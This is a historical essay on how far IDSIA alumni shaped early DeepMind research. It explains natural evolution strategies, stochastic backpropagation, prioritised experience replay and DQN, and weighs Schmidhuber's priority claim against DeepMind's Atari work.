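It was less successful at copying a sequence a given number of times. After training with up to ten repetitions, it could continue past ten, but it couldn't keep count or stop at the right point. In another task, the network was given a list of items and then one of them again, and had to produce the item that came next in the list. It trained on lists of up to six items and was nearly perfect on lists of twelve. All of these were small artificial problems, and the researchers described the results as preliminary.

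The Neural Turing Machine continues Graves's earlier research. LSTM inspired the way it writes, served as one of its two kinds of controller, and was the baseline it was compared against. However, the version without LSTM learned the list task faster than the version with it. The design also drew on models of human working memory and on recent work on attention, which lets a network focus on part of its input. Graves had published on attention in 2013, and Dzmitry Bahdanau's group published on it in 2014.

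### Wierstra and Schaul: natural evolution strategies

Wierstra and Schaul spent much of their time at IDSIA on training without correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It is often a neural network, whose weights determine what the agent does. Policy search changes the policy directly, based on the total reward, without first estimating the value of each action as Q-learning does. In its simplest form, you change the weights at random, play a whole game, and keep the change if the score goes up.

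This approach treats the game as a black box, so it works even when nobody can calculate how a small change in the weights would affect the score. But blind guessing is slow when a network has thousands of weights. Natural evolution strategies make better use of the scores. Wierstra, Schaul, Jan Peters and Schmidhuber introduced them in 2008, and a longer journal version followed in 2014. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) describes the method in detail.

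The method does not keep a single candidate solution. It keeps a probability distribution over candidates, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve), whose mean is the current best guess and whose width determines how far the search ranges. It repeatedly draws a batch of candidates, measures how good each one is, and changes the distribution to raise the expected result. It estimates the gradient, the direction of the change, as

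∇J(θ) ≈ (1/λ) × Σ f(z_k) × ∇ log π(z_k | θ)

- θ stands for the parameters of the distribution π, such as its mean and width.
- J(θ) is the expected fitness, the average score of candidates from that distribution.
- z_k is one of the λ candidates in the batch, and f(z_k) is its score.
- ∇ log π(z_k | θ) is the change in θ that would make z_k more likely.

Say the mean is 0, the width is 1, and the batch contains the candidates 1 and −1, with scores of 3 and 1. The first candidate contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and the second contributes 1 × (−1) = −1. These contributions average 1, so the mean moves right, towards the better candidate.

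The last term for the mean is (z − μ)/σ², where μ is the mean and σ the width. If the width is 0.01 and the candidates are 0.01 and −0.01, with the same scores as before, the estimate becomes 100. The search has to narrow to find a precise answer, but the narrower it gets, the larger and less stable its steps become. Eventually one of them throws the search far from the answer. Wierstra and colleagues suspected that this was one of the main reasons nobody had developed such a method before.

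The "natural" correction measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, rather than by how much it changes the parameters. Moving the mean by 1 hardly affects a Gaussian with a width of 100, but it moves one with a width of 0.01 to an entirely different place. The correction multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. For the mean of a Gaussian with width σ, this means multiplying by σ². The two estimates of 1 and 100, for widths of 1 and 0.01, become 1 and 0.01, which is one width in each case.

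Shun-ichi Amari had introduced the natural gradient in 1998, so the new part was using it in evolutionary search. The method also replaces raw scores with values based on rank, which stops one outlier from dominating a batch. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (Sun, Schaul and colleagues, 2012), first presented in 2009, added a fast way to calculate the exact correction and a way to reuse candidates from the previous batch. Wierstra and Schaul both listed IDSIA as their affiliation on that paper.

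### Wierstra: stochastic backpropagation

In *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014), Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra trained networks at DeepMind to generate data such as images of handwritten digits. A recognition network turns an image into a Gaussian over hidden variables. The program draws values from this Gaussian, and a second network turns them back into an image. The two networks should learn together, but ordinary backpropagation has no rule for sending an error through the random draw between them.

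One of their solutions is to write the draw as z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is random noise from a fixed Gaussian. The noise no longer depends on the network, and z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, so the error can pass through it to the recognition network.

Natural evolution strategies and stochastic backpropagation solve much the same mathematical problem of finding how the average of a function over a Gaussian changes when the Gaussian changes. Natural evolution strategies use only the function's values, while stochastic backpropagation also uses its derivatives. Take the function f(z) = z and a Gaussian with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the function equals the mean, so the correct gradient with respect to the mean is 1. If the draws are 11 and 9, the evolutionary formula gives 11 and −9, which average to 1 but are each far from it. Stochastic backpropagation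 gives 1 for every draw.

Rezende and colleagues made a similar comparison with REINFORCE, an older method whose estimate resembles the evolutionary one. They showed that the variance of REINFORCE grows in proportion to the number of random variables, while the variance of their own method stays below a constant. This difference matters a great deal for a model with hundreds of hidden variables. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their model scored 86.60 (lower is better), which was competitive, though the best competing model scored about 84.55. Their model could also fill in images that were missing 60% or 80% of their pixels.

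Wierstra was therefore still working on a problem from his IDSIA years, but he had given up the black-box approach. Graves provides another link to Schmidhuber's group, since he had used some of the same mathematics in 2011 to train large networks. But Graves had followed Manfred Opper and Cédric Archambeau, and Diederik Kingma and Max Welling developed stochastic backpropagation independently at the same time as Wierstra's team, so researchers evidently didn't need a background at IDSIA to arrive at the idea.

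### Schaul: prioritised experience replay

Schaul's best-known early work at DeepMind improved DQN, the company's Atari-playing system. DQN stores its last million experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. It learns from random batches of 32 and replays each experience about eight times on average. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), Schaul, Quan and colleagues argued that an agent can learn more from some experiences than from others and should replay the more useful ones more often.

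They measured this by surprise, using the temporal-difference error. The agent first estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. After the action, it compares that estimate with the reward it received plus the estimated value of the new situation, and the difference is the error. A large error suggests that the agent still has something to learn, though noise can also cause one.

The probability of replaying experience i is

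P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α

where p_i is the experience's priority, which is higher when the error is larger, and α controls how much priorities matter. If two experiences have priorities of 4 and 1, setting α to 0 gives each a probability of 50%, as in ordinary replay. With α at 1, the probabilities are 80% and 20%. Always choosing the largest error would be risky, because an experience with a small error at first might never come up again. Frequent replay also distorts what the agent learns, so the method makes each update from a frequently replayed experience smaller, and gradually strengthens this correction during training.

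Schaul and colleagues tested prioritised replay with DQN and with Double DQN, a later version that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate rewards. They scored each on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

| System | Games | Median score, uniform replay | Median score, prioritised replay | Games improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 49 | 48% | 106% | 41 |
| Double DQN | 57 | 111% | 128% | 42 |

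The figures for Double DQN come from the better of two variants. The other, which sets priorities by the rank of the errors, raised Double DQN's median only from 111% to 113% but more than doubled the median for DQN, so its benefit depended heavily on the system it was added to. Overall, agents with prioritised replay learned about twice as fast.

This was a bigger break from earlier work for Schaul than stochastic backpropagation was for Wierstra. Schaul had written his doctoral thesis on black-box optimisation, which uses only the final score, and now worked on an agent that learns from individual rewards and uses backpropagation. The main ideas also came from outside IDSIA. Long-Ji Lin had published on experience replay in 1992, and Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson had used priorities to make planning more efficient in 1993. Schaul and colleagues did cite a 1991 paper by Schmidhuber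 on curiosity, for the idea that an experience may become useful only once the agent is more competent. They also thanked Wierstra, Graves and 14 other colleagues for discussions and feedback.

### Evolution strategies at OpenAI

While Wierstra and Schaul were working on other methods, the rival laboratory OpenAI took up their earlier one. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used evolution strategies to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. None of the five authors had come from IDSIA. They classed their method as a natural evolution strategy, cited the papers by Wierstra and Schaul, and kept the practice of ranking scores. They also called it closely related to a 2010 method by Frank Sehnke and others, including Graves and Schmidhuber, but noted that other researchers had arrived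 at the same gradient estimate under different names, one as early as 1992.

OpenAI's version was simpler. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit in adapting the Gaussian's width during training, so they kept it fixed and equal in every direction. The natural correction, which gave the method its name, then only multiplies every step by the same constant, so OpenAI in effect dropped it and kept the gradient estimate.

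Salimans and colleagues' main contribution was to run the method on many processors at once. Normally, processors that train a network together have to exchange long lists of changes to its weights. Salimans and colleagues gave every processor the same random seeds, so each could reconstruct the changes the others had tried and needed only their scores. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

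On Atari, evolution strategies did better than A3C, a DeepMind algorithm that Graves had helped develop, in 23 games and worse in 28. They trained for about an hour per game, while A3C trained for a day. In most games they needed between 3 and 10 times as much data to match A3C, but they used less computation for each game played because they did not use backpropagation.

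## How far IDSIA shaped early DeepMind

Four people from one institute, including a founder, could well have shaped a young company. But to conclude that IDSIA seeded DeepMind's research culture, we need four premises:

1. The alumni came early enough to affect the company's habits.
2. They held posts from which they could steer its hiring and research.
3. What they brought was distinctive of IDSIA.
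4. DeepMind would have been different without it.

There is good evidence that they came early. The other premises are harder to establish.

### Early arrivals

Legg was a founder of DeepMind. The evidence for Wierstra's early role comes mainly from Schmidhuber, who says that Wierstra and Legg were the first people at DeepMind with both AI publications and computer science doctorates. Nobody outside IDSIA seems to have confirmed this, and it depends on who counts as being "at" DeepMind. David Silver, who later led the AlphaGo project, completed his doctorate at the University of Alberta in 2009. According to course notes from the university, he was a consultant for DeepMind from the beginning and became its full-time head of reinforcement learning in 2013. In a 2017 University of Alberta article, Hassabis also called Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at Alberta, "our first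 ever adviser". They had met about seven years earlier, when the company was a handful of people. Schmidhuber may therefore be right about employees, but DeepMind was taking advice from Alberta just as early.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013), which introduced DQN, lists DeepMind email addresses for Graves and Wierstra. An address doesn't prove that someone was an employee. Martin Riedmiller, a professor in Freiburg, had one too, yet Business Insider's *The 14 most impressive AI scientists working at Google DeepMind* reported in December 2015 that he had joined only nine months before. For Graves and Wierstra, however, the notice that USI published after the sale also supports the conclusion that they were employees.

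In January 2014, the machine-learning researcher Mikio Braun, an outsider, picked out four researchers in *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*: Legg, Graves, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Riedmiller. He guessed that the purchase might bring Google about 50 experts. If so, the four IDSIA alumni made up about 8% of them.

### What the alumni could decide

According to Business Insider, Legg was DeepMind's chief science officer until Google bought the company, and then became a research scientist. He very likely had some say in whom DeepMind hired before the sale. Schmidhuber describes Wierstra as Legg's friend, and several of Hutter's students joined later. They seem to have come through Legg's contacts, though it is unclear who approached whom.

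Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Mallaby also used accounts from critics and rivals. Even so, a book centred on Hassabis may well understate his colleagues' contributions, just as Schmidhuber's memoir may overstate them. Millicosm's *Book Review* gives Legg an important part in the founding but leaves out Wierstra, Graves and Schaul. Because a review is short, their omission is only weak evidence that these three mattered less.

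Author lists are a rough guide to who did the research. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) extended DQN to 49 games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) presented AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion 5–0.

| List | People | IDSIA alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Mnih and colleagues, 2013 (Atari) | 7 | 2: Graves, Wierstra |
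| Braun, January 2014 | 4 | 2: Legg, Graves |
| Mnih and colleagues, 2015 (Atari) | 19 | 3: Graves, Wierstra, Legg |
| Business Insider, December 2015 | 14 | 2: Legg, Graves |
| Silver and colleagues, 2016 (Go) | 20 | 0 |

Among the three research papers, the alumni's share was highest on the first Atari paper. Their five co-authors had come from Toronto, New York University, Alberta, Edinburgh and Freiburg, so IDSIA had trained more of the authors than any other institution. But Graves had also been a postdoctoral researcher at Toronto, which ties with IDSIA if he counts for both. The alumni's share fell on the later papers, as one would expect in a growing company, though Silver and colleagues thanked Schaul for discussions and advice on AlphaGo.

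These counts can't show who had an idea, who did most of the work or who hired whom. Legg isn't an author of the 2013 paper, although he was chief science officer at the time. Choosing famous papers also leaves out the alumni's own projects, such as Graves's Neural Turing Machine. Business Insider's *The 21 smartest AI scientists working at Google DeepMind* (2015), a later version of the press list, explains that the reporters counted papers on DeepMind's website. Wierstra had co-written at least three DeepMind papers by then, as many as some of the people in the original 14, so he should probably have been included.

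The 2015 Atari paper includes a statement of who did what. Graves, Wierstra and Legg were among the ten people who worked out the problem and the technical framework. Legg was also one of four people who managed the project, and Graves was one of nine who wrote the paper. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver and Andrei Rusu, none of them IDSIA alumni, developed and tested the algorithms. The alumni therefore helped choose and frame DeepMind's best-known early problem, which is close to what "research culture" means.

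### How DQN worked

DQN took its rewards from the game's score. Its input was the last four screen frames, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single frame would not show which way a ball was moving. The frames went into a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image and so can recognise an object wherever it appears. The network had one output for each action the game allowed. Each output estimated how much reward would follow that action, with later rewards counting for less.

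DQN learned by reducing the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between its estimate and a target:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

- r is the reward that the agent has just received.
- s′ is the new situation, and a′ is an action available there.
- Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate for that action, and "max" selects the highest.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

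Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 4. The agent moves left, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 5. If γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so training raises the estimate for "left" from 4 towards 5.5.

Because the target depends on the network's own estimates, errors can reinforce one another. In the 1990s, researchers showed that Q-learning with a neural network could become unstable, and most of the field moved to simpler linear methods. The program TD-Gammon had used a neural network to reach a superhuman level at backgammon, but early attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Many people concluded that backgammon was a special case.

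DQN used experience replay to stabilise learning. An agent whose current policy favours moving left will mostly collect data from the left, and training on that data alone could lock in a poor policy. Replay trains the agent on a mix of recent and earlier experience.

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on seven games with the same network and almost identical settings. The agent normally chose a new action every fourth frame, but they changed this to every third frame in Space Invaders because the longer interval made the blinking lasers invisible to it. The table compares DQN's average score with the best average score of earlier learning methods and with the median score of an expert human after about two hours of play on each game.

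| Game | Best earlier average | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN had the highest average score of any learning method in each of the seven games. But Mnih and colleagues claimed the best result in only six, because an evolutionary method had scored 1,720 in its best game of Space Invaders, against 1,075 for DQN. DQN beat the human expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It was far behind in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which require planning over longer periods. The 2015 version beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

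### Where the ideas in DQN came from

Mnih and colleagues wrote that the closest earlier work was perhaps neural fitted Q-learning, which their co-author Riedmiller had published in 2005. Like DQN, it trained a network to reduce a certain kind of error, but each update used all the data collected so far, so updates became slower as the data grew. DQN used small batches, which kept the time per update constant. In 2010, Sascha Lange and Riedmiller had applied the older method to camera images. They first trained a network to compress each image into a few numbers, then trained the system to choose actions from those numbers. DQN learned both parts together, so it could learn image features that were useful for choosing actions.

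"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" took experience replay from Long-Ji Lin, the software for running convolutional networks on graphics chips from Hinton's group in Toronto, and the Atari test platform from researchers at Alberta. None of the 26 works it cites came from IDSIA. Hinton co-wrote four of them and Sutton three. Graves co-wrote one, a speech-recognition paper from his time with Hinton.

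DQN also did not use LSTM, IDSIA's best-known invention. Mnih and colleagues gave the network a fixed set of four frames because histories of varying length are hard for a neural network to use. LSTM was designed to handle such histories, and two of Mnih's co-authors had spent years working on it in Lugano. They may have had good practical reasons to keep the system simple. Still, the design is evidence that DeepMind's early work on games did not continue Schmidhuber's programme.

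Legg and Hutter's idea that intelligence means doing well in many environments is a better candidate for a distinctive influence. DQN had to learn different games without special knowledge of any of them, and the 2015 paper cites *Universal Intelligence*. Joel Veness, an author of the 2015 paper who had helped to create the Atari platform, had also worked with Legg on the 2011 test of universal intelligence. These connections make it quite likely that the theory affected how DeepMind thought about its tests. But the 2015 paper also cites a competition in general game playing, so testing one program on many games was not unique to IDSIA.

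### The dispute over who was first

Schmidhuber argues that IDSIA solved the central problem of the Atari paper before DeepMind did. Mnih and colleagues had described DQN as the "first deep learning model" to learn control directly from high-dimensional sensory input by reinforcement learning. Schmidhuber now makes an almost identically worded claim for a system his group presented in July 2013. He adds the condition that it used no unsupervised pre-training, in which a network first learns to represent images without rewards. That condition excludes Lange and Riedmiller's 2010 work.

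The dates support his account. *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS* (Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues, May 2013) presented a network that drove a car in a racing simulator using only images from the driver's viewpoint. *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues, July 2013) added a second task, the control of a simulated octopus arm. DeepMind's paper followed in December.

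The driving network had over a million weights, far too many to evolve one by one. Koutnik and colleagues instead evolved a set of coefficients, which a mathematical transform turned into the full set of weights. In a simplified version, two coefficients c₀ and c₁ determine n weights:

w_j = c₀ + c₁ × cos(π(j + ½)/n), for j = 0, 1, …, n − 1

With c₀ = 1, c₁ = 2 and n = 4, the weights are about 2.85, 1.77, 0.23 and −0.85. The same two coefficients could produce a thousand weights along the same smooth curve, and more coefficients allow more complicated patterns. Searching for coefficients instead of individual weights makes the search much smaller, but it can only find networks whose weights follow such patterns.

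IDSIA's system and DeepMind's DQN learned in very different ways. IDSIA's system tried out whole networks and kept variations of those that performed well, while DQN adjusted one network by backpropagation, using the individual rewards it received during play. IDSIA reported results on two control tasks, whereas DeepMind used one design for seven games.

Whether IDSIA was first depends partly on the definitions of "reinforcement learning" and "deep". Koutnik and colleagues described their tasks as reinforcement learning, and Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with an evolutionary method. But the OpenAI researchers who revived evolution strategies in 2017 presented them as an alternative to reinforcement learning. "Deep" is also debatable, although a recurrent network has many computational steps if we count each time step. If both terms are defined broadly, Schmidhuber has a good case that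 IDSIA was first.

*A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls DeepMind's work "the first to convincingly demonstrate" learning from raw observations using only a reward signal. That judgement is compatible with an earlier, more limited success at IDSIA.

Mnih and colleagues did not cite either IDSIA paper in their 2013 paper or in the main reference list of their 2015 paper. In the 2015 abstract, they claimed to have built the first agent that could excel at a diverse range of tasks. That claim is harder to dispute on the basis of IDSIA's driving system. Schmidhuber objected to that abstract too, and in *On Learning to Think* (2015) he again pointed to the networks that had learned to drive from video. DeepMind's researchers do not seem to have replied publicly.

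A fair history of the field should mention the IDSIA papers, but they add little evidence that IDSIA influenced DeepMind. None of the four alumni co-wrote either paper, and DeepMind used a different method. If anything, the comparison shows how far DeepMind's approach had moved from the one Schmidhuber's group was still pursuing.

### DeepMind without IDSIA

DeepMind had several other sources of people and ideas. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had run a video-game company, Elixir, before he studied neuroscience at University College London. He did not need a theory from IDSIA to interest him in games. His neuroscience may also have influenced DeepMind's work. The 2015 Atari paper cites studies of how the brain replays experiences in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. But the 2013 version already used replay and cited only Lin for it, so DeepMind may have used neuroscience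 more to interpret the method than to devise it.

The University of Alberta has a particularly strong claim. According to the university, about a dozen of its alumni worked at DeepMind in London in 2017, when the company opened its first international research laboratory in Edmonton. That is several times the number from IDSIA, though DeepMind had grown much larger since Google bought it. Silver had started working on computer Go during his doctorate at Alberta, and he called AlphaGo the culmination of 12 years of research. Millicosm also writes that DeepMind managed some of the easier Atari games but needed Silver's expertise to complete the work.

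Much of DeepMind's early expertise in deep learning came from Toronto and New York University. Mnih, the first author of both Atari papers, had completed his doctorate under Hinton at Toronto. Kavukcuoglu, the second author, had worked with LeCun on object recognition at New York University. Two of DeepMind's founders, Legg and Hassabis, met at University College London, and some of its researchers later came from there. With so many experts from outside IDSIA, the company could probably have built DQN and AlphaGo without Wierstra, Graves or Schaul. It would have been less likely to produce the Neural Turing Machine, which grew out of Graves's earlier work.

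DeepMind's way of organising research seems to have come mainly from Hassabis. In a 2016 interview with the Guardian, quoted in Infoproc's *DeepMind and Demis Hassabis* (2016), he described it as a mixture of academia and start-up. He relied on what he called "glue minds", people who understood several fields well enough to see connections between them. They checked on the working groups every few weeks and moved engineers and resources to promising projects. He thought this let three or four people build on one researcher's idea almost immediately, which rarely happened in universities. His account of his own company is probably flattering, but none of the practices he described suggests IDSIA's influence.

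According to *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's history, Hassabis put science ahead of engineering, and he and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's approach as brute force. IDSIA also valued basic research, but so did most of the universities DeepMind hired from.

Of the four, Legg was the most essential to DeepMind's founding. In Millicosm's account, Silver was still wary after a bad experience at Elixir, so Hassabis turned to Legg. Legg already believed in AGI and introduced Hassabis to the small community that took it seriously, including Hutter and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to surpass humans. Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor.

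Without Legg, DeepMind might have started later, with different funding or a less ambitious goal. IDSIA deserves part of the credit because it supported his work on machine intelligence, but Legg was interested in the subject before he went to Lugano, and he met Hassabis after he left.
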